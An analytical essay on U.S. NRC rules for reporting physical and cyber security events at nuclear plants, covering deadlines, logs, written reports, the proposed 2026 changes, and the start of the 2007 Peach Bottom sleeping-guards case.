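The third row depends on when the ten minutes begin. If they begin when the alarm fails, the licensee has missed the limit by almost seven hours. If they begin when somebody notices the failure, a guard who arrives at 09:08 is on time. Oddly, the licensee would then only have to record that nobody was watching that part of the fence for most of the night.

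In 1987, NRC staff mostly counted time from discovery, but they ruled out this result in two ways. They expected licensees to notice immediately when an alarm zone failed. And if a barrier had been flawed for some time, they did not accept a substitute put in place more than ten minutes after the flaw arose, no matter how quickly the licensee acted once it knew.

The present rule refers to the time set in the security plan but does not specify when that time starts. The examples in the NRC's 2024 guide favour calling the NRC. One example is the discovery of a design flaw, with no exception for a licensee that compensates for the flaw quickly. This makes sense if nothing has compensated for the flaw since the equipment was installed. The same reasoning applies to an alarm that was dead from 02:00 to 09:00.

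The eight hours run from discovery, so the site that took seven hours to notice has until 17:00, while the site that was four minutes late with its guard has until 10:00. Sites with worse monitoring can therefore get later deadlines. This problem is hard to avoid entirely, because a licensee can't report what it doesn't know.

The footprints suggest that someone entered, and an apparent entry must be reported within four hours. The shift finds them at 09:30, so it must call by 13:30. It can report the dead alarm zone in the same call, because the Code of Federal Regulations does not require a licensee to report something under the eight-hour provision if it has already reported it under a faster one.

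If the shift finds at 11:00 that an authorized groundskeeper left the footprints, it no longer has an entry to report, but it still has to call about the alarm zone by 17:00. If the footprints lead to a forced door at a store of enriched uranium, the licensee probably has reason to believe that someone attempted a theft, and it has one hour to report it.

If there is evidence of an entry, the licensee has to report it even if a guard arrived promptly. If the guard who arrived at 02:08 finds a stranger's footprints at 02:30, the licensee has to call by 06:30. The intruder may have crossed in the eight minutes before the guard came.

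### Borderline failures

The NRC's *Reporting and Recording Safeguards Events* (2011), a draft guide to the rule the agency was then proposing, warned that adding or removing one fact could move almost any of its examples into a different category. The same is true of the everyday failures below.

**A camera out in fog.** NRC staff give no example of a camera failing in fog, but the 1987 guide covers the failure of a camera in a single zone where the intrusion sensors still work. The licensee could log the failure if, within ten minutes, it posted an observer who could assess the entire zone. In thick fog, an observer may see no farther than the camera could, so one person would probably not be enough. The licensee might need several people along the zone, or different equipment. If it can't arrange this in the time its plan allows, and someone could get in undetected as a result, it has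 to call the NRC.

Fog that blocks a camera's view should lead to much the same answer, since the camera provides no useful picture even though it isn't broken. A sensible security plan would provide for fog.

If the lock on a vital-area door fails, the alarm station detects it at once and an armed guard arrives in time, the licensee records the event. If a worker left the door unlocked at the end of the previous shift, it may have been open and unattended for hours, so the licensee should call within eight hours. If the door's records show that someone without permission to enter that area went through, the licensee has four hours to call.

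Planned work is different. In 1987, NRC staff did not want even a log entry if maintenance workers cut through a vital-area wall to install a pipe, as long as they had approval, had coordinated with the security staff and had proper compensatory measures in place. The log was meant to show where security had failed, and it had not failed in this case.

**A badge left active after a dismissal.** The closest example in the NRC's 2024 guide is poor control over badges, keys or passwords that could have let an unauthorised person in, although nobody tried. The licensee must call within eight hours. A dismissed worker's active badge seems to fit this example, because he is no longer authorised. The licensee doesn't need to call if the badge stopped working when he last left, as with a badge lost away from the site. If he has used it to get in since his dismissal, the licensee must call within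 four hours.

It is less clear whether the licensee can avoid the call by cancelling the badge as soon as it learns of the mistake. Under the 1987 guide, a site could log a lost badge instead of calling if it cancelled the badge within ten minutes of discovering the loss and made sure nobody had misused it. The 2024 example has no such allowance. If the badge was active for a week, the licensee would do better to call.

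**Missing guards.** A shortage of guards can also be a security failure. In 1987, a site that fell below its minimum number of guards had to report within an hour unless it filled the places within ten minutes with guards on call or with trained managers and operators. The 2024 guide has no general example of a shortage, but it covers strikes. A licensee must tell the NRC within eight hours if it expects its guards to strike within 48 hours, and within four hours if the strike has begun.

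**Failed lighting.** NRC staff have changed their advice about lights. A version of the guide dated April 2022 gave this example of an eight-hour event: all the protected-area lighting fails together with the perimeter's detection, assessment or delay system. In the 2024 guide, either failure is enough if the licensee does not compensate for it. A plant that loses all this lighting and does not compensate now matches the example even if its alarms keep working.

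The April 2022 version also describes a serious failure that the licensee has to record but not call about. This is a breakdown in background checks, in which a site repeatedly fails to obtain or review information that would have led it to refuse someone access. No call is required because the NRC does not consider a person the site approved to be "unauthorised", even if the approval was a mistake. But a vetting process that has failed several times may be more dangerous than a lock that went uncovered for fifteen minutes, which does require a call.

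### Weaknesses that quick cover does not excuse

Some weaknesses require a call even if the licensee covers them within minutes.

The clearest case is a previously unrecognised vulnerability that could prevent the licensee from carrying out its protective strategy for any target set, which the licensee must report within four hours. Suppose a drill shows that a new storage building blocks the view from a defensive position, and attackers could now reach a target set before the guards could stop them. No equipment has failed, and the site may be able to move a guard within five minutes, but it still has to call because § 73.1200(e) has no exception for compensatory measures here.

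This is stricter than the treatment of a dead alarm, with good reason. A dead alarm weakens one part of the defence, while a flaw in the strategy may mean that the whole defence would have failed. The flaw may also have existed for years, and other plants with a similar layout could have it.

The provision applies only if the licensee had not recognised the vulnerability before and the vulnerability is serious enough to prevent the strategy from working. A weakness that could do no more than let someone through the fence is treated as a failure to be reported within eight hours.

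That line is not always easy to draw, even for NRC staff. Their eight-hour example of a design flaw is a required vehicle barrier that does not return to its secure position when the power fails. But they call a vehicle barrier "required" when the site needs it to carry out its protective strategy, so a flaw in one could be a four-hour event. They may have assumed that the guards could still protect every target set without the barrier. A licensee that is not sure its guards could do so should use the four-hour deadline.

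**Suspended security measures.** A site sometimes chooses to suspend a security measure, for example by opening a vital-area door during a fire and letting firefighters through without the usual checks. The NRC requires power reactors to report any suspension within four hours, even if a guard stands at the door throughout. This rule covers more events than the 1987 guide did, but allows more time to report them. Under that guide, a suspension during an emergency required a one-hour report only if it was uncompensated and could allow undetected or unauthorised access.

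**Tampering.** The cause of a failure can matter as much as its effect. If an alarm cable at a reactor wears through and a guard arrives in time, the licensee records the failure. But if somebody cut the cable on purpose, the licensee has to consider the rules on tampering, which also have no exception for compensatory measures. It must report the cut within four hours if the cut could prevent the guards from protecting a target set.

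If the cut could not have done so, the reporting duty is less certain. The text of § 73.1200(g) covers tampering with a reactor's structures, systems and components without limiting this to safety equipment, so the cut cable would be an eight-hour event. In one part of the 2024 guide, NRC staff apply the eight-hour duty to tampering with safety-related equipment, which may not include an alarm cable. In another part, they say the NRC meant to cover tampering with any of a reactor's structures, systems and components. The second reading fits the regulation's text better.

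NRC staff do not treat poor paperwork as tampering. For example, if a trained technician does authorised work on a security system and the licensee later finds that his qualification had lapsed, the staff recommend that the licensee record the event but not phone the NRC about it.

NRC staff also list some equipment failures as one-hour events. These include the loss of every radio channel the guards need to carry out the protective strategy, the loss of all outside communications that the regulations require, and a complete loss of power to security systems if it affects that strategy.

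The text of the rule gives little basis for treating these failures as urgent, though doing so makes sense because a site that can't detect intruders or direct its guards is in serious trouble. The one-hour list in § 73.1200(c) covers theft, damage, tampering, explosives and warnings of attack, but does not mention equipment that fails by itself, so a licensee could argue that it has four or eight hours to report such a failure. Relying on that argument would be unwise, especially as the licensee may not know at first whether the power failed by itself or somebody cut it.

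### What the NRC loses when failures stay in the log

When a licensee compensates for a security failure in time, the record now stays in the licensee's own log. In 1987, licensees had to send the NRC a copy of that log every three months. NRC staff explained that events recurring at one facility or across the industry might reveal a defect in a security programme or a more general trend. The NRC could not decide whether to act on a trend unless licensees told it about the events.

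The current rule has no such requirement. In the 2011 draft, the NRC said its inspectors periodically review the log during routine inspections. This should work reasonably well for a single plant. If the same alarm zone fails every month, an inspector who reads the log can see that and ask why.

The rule works less well when the same fault affects several plants. Suppose twelve plants use a make of fence sensor that fails after heavy rain, and each posts a guard within the time allowed. All twelve have followed the rule, so none has to call the NRC. The NRC will learn that the sensor is faulty only if its inspectors compare what they read at different sites.

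The same gap could hide an attacker's preparations. Someone could damage a sensor in a way that looked like wear, then time how long the guards took to arrive. If the site mistook the damage for wear, it would record a compensated failure. The NRC's argument that reports from several sites can reveal a pattern applies here too, although the great majority of broken sensors will not have been sabotaged.

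The case against making licensees telephone about every compensated failure is strong. Security equipment breaks so often that the calls would take up the time of guards and NRC staff, and nearly all of them would concern worn parts. The NRC could avoid this by collecting the records in batches, as it did in 1987. A better objection to collecting them is that a central file of weak points at every nuclear plant would itself be worth stealing. The NRC could reduce that risk by collecting only the type of equipment and the cause of each failure, without its location. Those details would be enough to reveal the faulty sensor, but perhaps not the attacker.

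The log can also hide mistakes, because the licensee itself decides whether its guard arrived in time and whether the weakness could have let anyone in. In the 2011 draft, the NRC complained of past confusion, wrong decisions and "a reluctance to report security events". To encourage reporting, it promised that a licensee could withdraw an invalid report without harming its security performance indicators. That helps a careful licensee that is unsure whether to report. But if a licensee wrongly puts an eight-hour event in its log, the NRC may not find out until an inspector reads the entry, long after the deadline for the call.

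## The telephone call, the written report and the log

Once a supervisor judges an event reportable, someone at the site calls the NRC Headquarters Operations Center, which takes calls day and night. *New Physical Security Event Notification and Suspicious Activity Reporting Rule* (Reed, 2023), by an NRC security specialist, gives licensees a single telephone number for these calls. The NRC's *Supporting Statement for Information Collections Contained in 10 CFR Part 73*, prepared for the 2023 rule, counts 138 sites covered by the duty to call, including 56 power reactor sites in operation or under construction.

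The NRC requires a telephone call so that its duty officers can ask questions, which they can't do with a form or an email. The licensee can use any working telephone. If the event concerns a shipment, the control centre that tracks the vehicle may make the call on the licensee's behalf.

### Who hears first

The Three Mile Island case showed that when a site is under attack, NRC staff put defending it, asking the police for help and notifying state officials of an emergency ahead of the 15-minute call to the NRC. The licensee must then call as soon as possible.

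A few minutes' delay could still matter to other sites. The NRC wants the fast call partly to defeat "poorly-synchronized multiple-site attacks", in which the second group of attackers strikes later than the first. If every group struck at the same time, a call could not warn the other sites in time.

If the licensee combines its emergency report and its security report in one call to the NRC, it must name each regulation it is reporting under. The combined call doesn't count as telling the state.

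Licensees must report suspicious activity in the fixed order described earlier: police, FBI, NRC and, for aircraft, the control tower. They must arrange contacts at the FBI field office and the tower in advance, and list these and the police contacts in their procedures. In June 2026 the NRC proposed letting licensees depart from this order when they think the circumstances warrant it. The proposal would also replace the local tower with the appropriate aviation office, because licensees had found it hard to meet the requirement to contact towers.

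For an attempted theft or an attempted entry, § 73.1200 requires a call only to the NRC, not to the police or the FBI, although the site's own plans provide for police help. The reporting rule does require a call to the FBI when a stranger has been testing the fence, but no longer requires it once he starts to climb. A sensible site would call the FBI anyway, but a rule written from scratch would probably require that call in both cases.

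The rule also covers missing machine guns and other restricted weapons, which a licensee may hold only with the NRC's approval. When it prepared the 2023 rule, the NRC knew of no site that had applied for that approval. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a licensee that finds such a weapon missing must immediately tell the federal firearms bureau, the ATF, and then tell the NRC within an hour. It must also tell the local police as soon as possible and within 48 hours at most, which seems long.

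### Staying on the line

The NRC may ask the caller to keep a line open after any of these calls, whether the deadline was 15 minutes or eight hours. If the site is under attack, the licensee can first finish its other required calls, make the plant safe, organise the defence and get help from the police.

The person on the line has to know the site's security, operations or emergency organisation. They can take the call wherever the licensee thinks suitable, and NRC staff let them move around or do other work as long as they can answer questions. This flexibility matters on a night shift, when the people who understand the event best are also dealing with it.

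### Reporting a weakness without revealing it

A useful report often contains details an attacker would want, such as which stretch of fence has no working alarm. Much of this is *Safeguards Information*, which is unclassified but legally protected, and licensees normally may not discuss it on an ordinary telephone.

The rule makes an exception for event notifications. A general exception already allows people to pass on Safeguards Information over an ordinary line in "emergency or extraordinary conditions", and the NRC treats every required call about a security event as such a condition. This is a broad reading of "extraordinary", since it covers even a call about a broken lock that is due within eight hours. NRC staff recommend using secure equipment if the site has it available, but they don't want a licensee to miss a deadline while looking for it.

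I think the priority is right. An eavesdropper could exploit the call only by listening at that moment and reaching the gap before the licensee closed it, whereas a late report is certain to leave the NRC uninformed until it arrives.

The exception applies only to real events. In a drill, the caller must leave Safeguards Information out or use secure equipment, because there is no emergency to justify the risk. If a real emergency interrupts the drill, the exception applies.

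The 2026 proposal would make secure calls easier, so licensees should need the exception less often. Licensees may now discuss Safeguards Information only over technology that the NRC has approved. Under the proposal, the NRC would accept commercial encryption that meets a federal standard, without approving each system. Draft guidance would cover precautions such as switching off automatic transcription and recording.

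Classified information has stricter rules, which matter most at plants with classified enrichment technology. The caller rings the ordinary number and asks for a transfer to a secure telephone. If the site's secure line is down, perhaps because of the attack, the licensee still has to meet the deadline. The caller then tells the NRC that the secure line is unavailable and gives the required information without the classified details. For an armed attack, the caller could name the site, report that armed people are inside the fence, and describe the state of the fighting.

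If the event is serious enough, NRC emergency managers can direct the licensee to give classified details over the open line anyway. The licensee must later document in its written report that instruction and the details the licensee disclosed.

### The written report

Within 60 days of the call, the licensee must send the NRC a written report. Power reactors use a standard form, NRC Form 366, and licensees outside the reactor event-reporting system write a letter. The report has to make sense to a reader who knows about nuclear security in general but has never seen the site. Under § 73.1205 of the Code of Federal Regulations, it opens with a short abstract and then gives a narrative that covers, where applicable:

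- when the event happened and when the licensee discovered it;
- the equipment or procedures affected, and any relevant conditions such as the weather;
- the root cause;
- whether human error, poor procedures or poor training contributed;
- whether similar events had happened before, and whether earlier fixes had failed;
- whether the same equipment or procedure keeps failing;
- the compensatory measures taken;
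- the corrective action, with dates.

Much of this is unknown when the licensee makes the call. In the case of the guard who reached the dead alarm zone at 02:14, four minutes late, the licensee may know by the 10:00 deadline only that the zone failed and that the guard was slow. Two months later it might know that water had got into a junction box, that the same box had leaked in the spring, that the repair had used the wrong seal, and that the guard was late because he was covering two posts. The licensee reports the failure to the NRC in the call, then explains in the written report why it happened and whether it is likely to happen again.

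If the licensee learns something significant after sending the report, it has to send a complete new version with the changes marked, so that readers don't have to work from separate amendments. The looser rules for the call don't apply to a report that contains Safeguards Information. The licensee has to mark, store and send it under the full protection rules, usually on paper or by secure electronic means.

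A licensee doesn't have to follow up a call with a written report if it called only because it had dealt with the police, or if the call concerned a missing restricted weapon or an adverse ATF finding about such weapons. It also doesn't have to write one after reporting suspicious activity, an exemption the NRC said was meant to keep the burden down.

### The proposal to drop some written reports

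In June 2026 the NRC proposed to stop requiring written reports after 15-minute and eight-hour calls. It would keep the requirement for one-hour and four-hour calls, so licensees would still have to file written reports on most attempted thefts and attempted entries.

The agency reasons that after an actual or expected attack, its staff would go to the site promptly, and they and the licensee would document the event well enough to make another report unnecessary. It considers eight-hour events to have low security significance, and inspectors can follow up on them at their next routine inspection.

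The first reason is fairly convincing. An attack on a nuclear plant would get a thorough investigation whether or not the licensee filled in a form, as the Three Mile Island intrusion did in 1993. However, the proposal removes the written report after an attack without changing the instruction that a licensee ordered to disclose classified details over an open line must document this in its written report. An attack is the most likely occasion for such an order.

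The logging rules weaken the case for dropping the eight-hour reports. A licensee doesn't have to log an event that it has telephoned to the NRC, and the proposal would not change this. If a guard covers a dead alarm zone in time, the licensee must write down the root cause and the corrective action. If the guard comes too late, which is worse, the licensee would have to telephone the NRC under the proposal, but neither § 73.1205 nor § 73.1210 would require it to write anything.

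Most licensees would probably write it up anyway in their ordinary maintenance and quality systems. They would also still have to phone the NRC again if they found something significant, which could include the cause. But "significant" leaves room for judgment, and a leaking junction box may not seem significant to a site that has no way of knowing that five other plants have the same box. An inspector's visit, whenever it comes, helps only at that plant. The written report goes in a standard form to NRC headquarters, where somebody can compare it with others.

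The NRC could answer most of this objection with little extra work by requiring licensees to log any event that they telephone in but don't have to report in writing. Licensees wouldn't have to write a formal report, and inspectors would still find the cause on file when they arrived.

The proposal would also change how long licensees keep copies of their written reports. They must now keep them for three years or until the licence ends, whichever is later. The NRC wants to change "later" to "earlier" because, it says, the old wording implied a duty that continued after the licence had ended. But the change would also shorten the retention period for plants that still hold a licence. A plant with twenty years left on its licence must now keep a report for all twenty, and under the proposal it could destroy the report after three. It would then be harder for the plant to say in its next report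 whether the same thing had happened before.

### Adding to a report or withdrawing it

Early reports are often wrong or incomplete, so the rule lets licensees correct them. If a licensee learns something significant after the call, such as the result of a bomb search, it must telephone again under § 73.1200(p).

Section 73.1200(q) also lets a licensee withdraw a report if the event turns out not to have happened, not to have been reportable, or to belong in the log. The licensee telephones the NRC, identifies the report and gives its reason. As the rule is worded, it doesn't need the NRC's agreement. Licensees had been withdrawing reports voluntarily for years, and the NRC wrote the practice into the 2023 rule.

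If the licensee withdraws its telephone report before sending the written report, it does not have to send one. If it withdraws the telephone report afterwards, it must send a revised written report that documents the withdrawal. It therefore has a reason to settle doubtful cases within the 60 days allowed for the written report.

Suppose that at 06:15, 15 minutes before the deadline, the supervisor in the earlier example still can't tell who left the footprints that a patrol found at 02:30. If every call committed the site to a root-cause investigation and a permanent report, he would be tempted to decide that they were probably a colleague's. Because he can withdraw the report, a mistaken call leads to two short conversations, whereas a wrong decision not to call could break the rule and leave an intruder unreported. He calls, and when he learns at 11:00 that a groundskeeper left the prints,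 he withdraws the report.

A call that the licensee later withdraws is also useful to the NRC, which can compare it with reports from other sites until then.

Because withdrawing a report is easy, a licensee could call on time, persuade itself that the event was innocent, and withdraw the report to avoid investigating. The licensee must give a reason, which is some protection because NRC staff can question a weak one. It also helps that a licensee must report significant new information but never has to withdraw anything, so it can leave the report standing if it isn't sure that the alarm was false.

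### The log

Under the rules of the early 1980s, licensees had to telephone the NRC about less serious security events within 24 hours. According to the NRC staff's guide, the agency replaced that call in 1987 with a log entry, also due within 24 hours, for its inspectors to read on site.

The log entry needs almost the same information as the written report, including the root cause, any human error, earlier similar events and the corrective action. A licensee will rarely know the root cause of an alarm failure within a day, so it presumably adds that later.

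The licensee can keep a separate security log, use its *corrective action programme*, or do both. A corrective action programme is the system in which a plant records faults of every kind, assigns somebody to fix them and checks that they did. It is useful for security because it is designed to find repeated faults. If the entries for one alarm zone all mention heavy rain, a search will show that water is the problem, and the maintenance staff may already have noticed the same problem in a nearby pump house. A guard who reads a paper log one shift at a time could easily miss the pattern.

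But many people at a plant use the corrective action programme, and most have no reason to know where the fence is weak. The Code of Federal Regulations therefore allows a licensee to keep part of the record in a restricted file, open only to people who need it for their work. The programme's entry might state that a sensor of a certain make failed in the rain, while the restricted file states which zone the sensor covered and how long the gap lasted. The general entries would also suit the comparison between sites suggested earlier.

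The log alone can understate a site's security failures, because the licensee may leave out events it telephoned to the NRC. If an alarm zone failed six times in a year and the guard was late for two of those failures, the log might show only the other four. To see the trend, the licensee has to read the log together with its written reports, but under the 2026 proposal it might have no written reports for the two failures it telephoned.

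### The procedure in brief

This is the procedure under the rule now in force.

| When | What the licensee does |
| --- | --- |
| During an attack | Defends the site, asks the police for help and notifies state officials of any emergency, then calls the NRC as soon as possible |
| After any other reportable event | Calls the NRC within the deadline, even if still unsure |
| After suspicious activity | Calls the police, the FBI, the NRC and, for aircraft, the control tower, in that order |
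| During the call | Keeps classified details off an ordinary line, and tells the NRC if the secure line is down |
| If the NRC asks | Keeps a line open, with a knowledgeable person on it |
| When the facts change | Telephones significant new information, or withdraws the report and gives the reason |
| Within 60 days of the call | Sends the written report, unless the event is exempt or the licensee has withdrawn the call |
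| Within 24 hours, if the event only has to be recorded | Writes it in the log or the corrective action programme, and restricts access to the sensitive details |
| Afterwards | Looks for repeated failures, corrects the cause and keeps the records |

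## Reporting cyberattacks on nuclear plants

An attacker can also turn off a plant's perimeter alarms over a computer network, or get malware into the equipment that shuts down the reactor, without entering a protected area. The rules on fences and doors don't fit such attacks well. In 2015 the NRC adopted a separate rule for them, § 73.77, and power reactor licensees have had to comply with it since May 2016. According to the NRC, none has ever made a notification under it.

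### What the rule covers

Section 73.77 builds on § 73.54, a 2009 requirement that power reactors protect certain digital systems against cyberattack. Section 73.54 covers systems that perform safety, security or emergency functions, and support equipment whose failure would harm those functions. Examples include the reactor's shutdown controls, the fence alarms and the lines for calling outside help. Ordinary generating equipment is also covered if it could affect the nuclear reaction, but the payroll system is not.

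NRC staff call such a computer or network a *critical digital asset*. Plants keep the more sensitive ones on networks with no outside connection, or behind a *data diode*, a device that lets data pass in only one direction.

Before 2015, licensees reported cyber events voluntarily. Those reports revealed, for example, malware in vendors' software updates, according to the notice of the final rule in the Federal Register (2015). But the scheme set no deadlines, and the NRC thought it might learn of some events late or never. As with armed attacks, it wanted early calls because one attacker can strike several plants, or several industries, at the same time.

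The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Burden calculation spreadsheet for Cyber Security Event Notifications Final Rule* (2015) assumed that preparing for the rule would take each of 65 respondents a one-time effort of 374 hours, or 24,310 hours in total.

The table follows the text of *Cyber security event notifications* in the Code of Federal Regulations. Most of the examples come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 5.83, *Cybersecurity Event Notifications* (2023). The contractor and the call to the FBI are invented.

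| Deadline | What the licensee must report or record | Example | Written report within 60 days? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour, by telephone | An attack that harmed a safety, security or emergency function | An attack knocks out the intrusion alarms | Yes |
| 4 hours, by telephone | An attack that could have harmed such a function but didn't | An attack disables the remote control of a vehicle barrier that is already blocking the road | Yes |
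| 4 hours, by telephone | A suspected or actual attack by someone with physical or electronic access, whatever its effect | A contractor deliberately loads malware onto a critical digital asset | Yes |
| 4 hours, by telephone | A cybersecurity event that the licensee has reported to another government agency, if no other part of the rule requires a call | The plant tells the FBI about a problem in its cybersecurity programme | No |
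| 8 hours, by telephone | Signs that someone is gathering intelligence or planning an attack | Someone sends an employee a tailored malicious e-mail, then phones to get the employee to open it | No |
| 24 hours, written record only | Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and failures in the cybersecurity programme | Staff turn off a security control for maintenance and forget to turn it back on, but nobody exploits the gap | No |

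Licensees telephone, correct and withdraw cyberattack reports in much the same way as reports of physical events. Unlike the physical rule, § 73.77 also requires the licensee to enter telephoned events in its corrective action programme, which is an improvement because the programme then holds the full list of failures and attacks.

One paragraph of § 73.77 lets licensees discuss Safeguards Information on an ordinary phone line when they report an event, but the next says they must use secure equipment. NRC staff follow the first paragraph in their guide.

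### Why the effect decides

Under the NRC's 2011 draft rule, the deadline for reporting a cyber weakness, like that for a failed fence alarm, depended on whether the licensee had compensated for it. The Nuclear Energy Institute objected that "compensatory" and "uncompensated" had no defined meaning in the plants' cybersecurity plans. The NRC agreed, and in the final rule it replaced that test with whether an attack had harmed, or could have harmed, a safety, security or emergency function.

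Commenters also wanted the word "malevolent" added, to exclude human error. The NRC refused, on the ground that the duty depends on the consequences of the act and not on its intent. That isn't quite how it works out. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines a cyberattack as an event in which there is reason to believe that an *adversary* has harmed one of these functions or tried to. An engineer who disables a vehicle barrier with a botched software update is presumably not an adversary, so the licensee would only record the mistake. (Oddly, the guide's model summary for a written report describes exactly this kind of botched update.)

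When the cause isn't obvious, the licensee may rule out ordinary mechanical or electrical faults before reporting. But, as with physical events, it can't delay the report until it has settled whether the event is reportable.

The effect test makes the cyber rule more lenient about weaknesses than the physical rule. A licensee must call the NRC about a failed alarm zone that nobody covers in time, but only has to record an unexploited hole in a firewall, however long it was open. The NRC seems to have changed its position on this. The Federal Register notice put events that allow exploitable access to a critical digital asset in the four-hour group, while the 2023 guide lists unexploited openings among the events to record.

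A licensee doesn't even have to record a flaw if the vendor discovers it and the plant patches it immediately. If the licensee thinks a flaw could affect the whole industry, NRC staff ask it to consider making a call, but the call is voluntary, as with the faulty fence sensor.

### Blocked e-mails and routine scanning

The guide's definition of a cyberattack includes attempts, but computers connected to the internet constantly receive automated probes and malicious e-mails. In the 2011 draft guide, NRC staff listed attacks stopped by security controls among the one-hour events. Another example covered malware on less protected networks. The industry complained that reporting so many attempts would burden both sides, and the NRC narrowed the reporting requirement to attacks that appear on a critical system or a protected network.

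Under the present guide, the licensee doesn't have to call within four hours if the attack got no further than a less protected network, or if security controls stopped it, provided that the attacker did not exploit a critical digital asset. A hacker who gets as far as the firewall therefore usually doesn't require a four-hour call, although a person who gets halfway up the fence does. This difference is reasonable because very few people try to climb into a nuclear plant, and a large share of those attempts are worth reporting.

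A skilled attacker who fails at the firewall can look like any other failed intruder. The duty to report within eight hours is meant to catch such attackers. It generally applies to activity that is coordinated or targeted, and only if the plant's security staff find the information credible. Malicious activity at the boundary of a protected network counts if it gives credible evidence of planning or intelligence gathering. The 2023 revision also clarified that attacks on supporting equipment, such as a kiosk that checks memory sticks for malware, may count.

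Suppose that a maintenance engineer receives an e-mail with malware attached:

- If the mail filter blocks it, the licensee has nothing to report.
- If he opens it and the malware infects his office computer but does nothing more, the licensee may report it voluntarily.
- If the malware secretly copies files from the office network to an unknown outsider, the licensee has eight hours to call.
- If he carries the malware on a memory stick to a critical digital asset, and it could have disabled the fence alarms but didn't, the licensee has four hours.
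- If the alarms do go down, it has one hour.

If the stick had been clean, the licensee would only have to record that he used it without permission. If he had brought the malware in deliberately, the licensee would have to call within four hours, even if the malware was harmless.

As the case of the copied files shows, the rule treats data stolen from outside the critical systems as a sign that someone may be preparing an attack. When a commenter suggested that the rule include attempts to steal business secrets, the NRC answered that these were outside the scope of § 73.54. When someone steals model weights, however, the copying itself is the main harm.

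### Ten years without a notification

In its June 2026 proposal, the NRC stated that no licensee had ever notified it under § 73.77. Licensees had instead used § 73.1200 for security events and §§ 50.72 and 50.73 for safety events. The agency proposes to remove the separate cyber notification requirements, have licensees report under those other rules depending on which function an attack affects, and withdraw Regulatory Guide 5.83. Until a final rule takes effect, § 73.77 still applies.

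The NRC's explanation, that the incidents were reported under other rules, has some support. Its statement implies that there were at least a few incidents to report. The rules also overlap a good deal. An attack that shuts down a reactor is likely to be reportable as a safety event, and one that disables the fence alarms may be reportable under § 73.1200. Under § 73.77, a licensee doesn't have to make a separate call if it has to report the event under § 50.72 or § 50.73.

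However, the same paragraph of the Code of Federal Regulations says that a report under those safety rules should also name the part of § 73.77 that applies. If licensees had included this reference, the absorbed cases would be easy to find. Perhaps licensees left it out, or the NRC doesn't count such a report as a notification under § 73.77, or the events didn't meet any of that section's criteria.

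Section 73.1200 also covers less than three of the ten years, because licensees have only had to comply with it since January 2024. They may have reported under the old § 73.71 before that, but the NRC didn't mention that rule in its statement. The NRC also didn't say how many incidents licensees reported under other rules.

A high reporting threshold must also explain part of the zero count, because the NRC deliberately excluded the most common attacks. Even some successful attacks may fall below it. Under the guide, tampering with a support system has no "adverse impact" if it makes a safety system activate properly or fail safe, as long as the result is not radiological sabotage. An attack that tricked a reactor into shutting down safely might therefore not meet the one-hour test, although the guide elsewhere lists an attack that interrupts normal operation as a one-hour event. The plant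 would probably report the shutdown under the safety rules anyway.

But the threshold for an eight-hour call isn't high. The suspicious loss of a login token for a critical system is enough, and so is an unauthorised person who stays near the plant and uses equipment that can scan for wireless networks, even if the attacker harms nothing and doesn't reach an isolated system. It would be surprising if nothing like this had happened at more than fifty reactor sites in ten years. Security staff may have judged each case not to be credible, or treated it as ordinary suspicious activity. They may also have made voluntary reports, which the guide encourages and which don't count as required notifications.

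It is also plausible that few attacks reach the isolated systems. The NRC says that all operating plants have fully implemented their cybersecurity plans. Malware can't cross a real gap between networks by itself, but people can carry it across on a memory stick or in a vendor's update, as the voluntary reports before 2015 suggest. NRC staff say that many of the guide's examples come from actual events at facilities the agency regulates, or from licensees' questions about particular events, but they don't identify which ones. Some of the events may have happened before the rule existed, so the examples are only weak evidence about the past ten years.

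Poor detection would also produce zero reports. Most of the deadlines start when the licensee discovers an attack, so a plant that never notices malware never has to report it, and its record looks the same as that of a plant no malware has reached.

On this evidence, the reporting threshold is high and the rules overlap. Together, these probably explain why there have been few notifications, but they don't so easily explain why there have been none. The evidence can't show whether attacks are rare or plants miss them, or how many cases were reported under other rules. The NRC could count the reports under those rules that involved a cyberattack. To find out whether plants miss attacks, it would need tests of whether staff find harmless files placed on plant systems.

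### What removing the notifications would change

A good practical reason for the proposal is that a rule based on the lost function is easier to follow than one based on the cause. When the fence alarms go down at 03:00, the shift knows which function it has lost but may not know whether the cause is a hacker or a blown fuse.

That approach is harder to apply to an attack that affected no function. If staff find dormant malware on a critical digital asset, or a contractor tries to install malware and fails, no alarm or pump has stopped working. The tampering provisions of § 73.1200 might cover some of these cases, and the suspicious activity rule might cover the e-mail followed by a phone call. But NRC staff wrote both mainly for physical events, so a licensee could reasonably doubt that they apply.

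Records of weaknesses are less likely to be lost, because plants have already committed in their cybersecurity plans to tracking failures in the corrective action programme. Reports of attempts and preparations are more at risk, and the NRC wanted those so that it could spot an attacker who tries several plants. It has never received one under § 73.77, so it wouldn't notice any difference at first. But if a licensee found dormant malware, no rule would plainly require it to call the NRC.

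## How reporting goes wrong

A plant where nobody reports security failures can have the same record as a plant that has none. In 2007 a guard at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania filmed colleagues asleep on duty. During roughly the same months, the plant's owner and the NRC looked into a warning about sleeping guards and found nothing wrong.

### Peach Bottom, 2007

The fullest account is *NRC's Response to Security-Related Concerns at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station*, in which the NRC's Office of the Inspector General examined how agency staff had handled the warning.

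Exelon held the licence for Peach Bottom, and a contractor, Wackenhut, supplied the guards. In late March 2007 a former Wackenhut security manager wrote to the NRC's resident inspectors, who work at the plant. He said that guards exhausted by overtime and 12-hour shifts were napping for 10 to 15 minutes or longer, some of them in the fortified towers meant for defending the site. Supervisors checked on the guards by radio, but colleagues woke the sleepers in time to answer. Some of those colleagues felt they had joined a cover-up but feared retaliation if they reported it.

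The former manager said guards kept quiet when anyone questioned them, so he advised the NRC to investigate covertly. He suggested putting cameras in the towers and in the "staging area" or ready room, where guards who are not on post may read or eat but must be ready to respond to an attack. He asked the NRC not to contact him and not to tell Exelon or Wackenhut about the letter.

The NRC's regional office decided that the letter raised no immediate safety issue, partly because the agency had failed to confirm earlier complaints about Peach Bottom's guards. One engineer later asked the Inspector General's staff how many times the NRC should review the same unsubstantiated allegations. On 30 April the office sent Exelon a summary of the concerns and asked it to investigate. The summary left out the suggestion about the staging area and how guards got around the radio checks. The same day,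 NRC inspectors began a five-day security inspection at Peach Bottom, but they did not check whether guards were sleeping.

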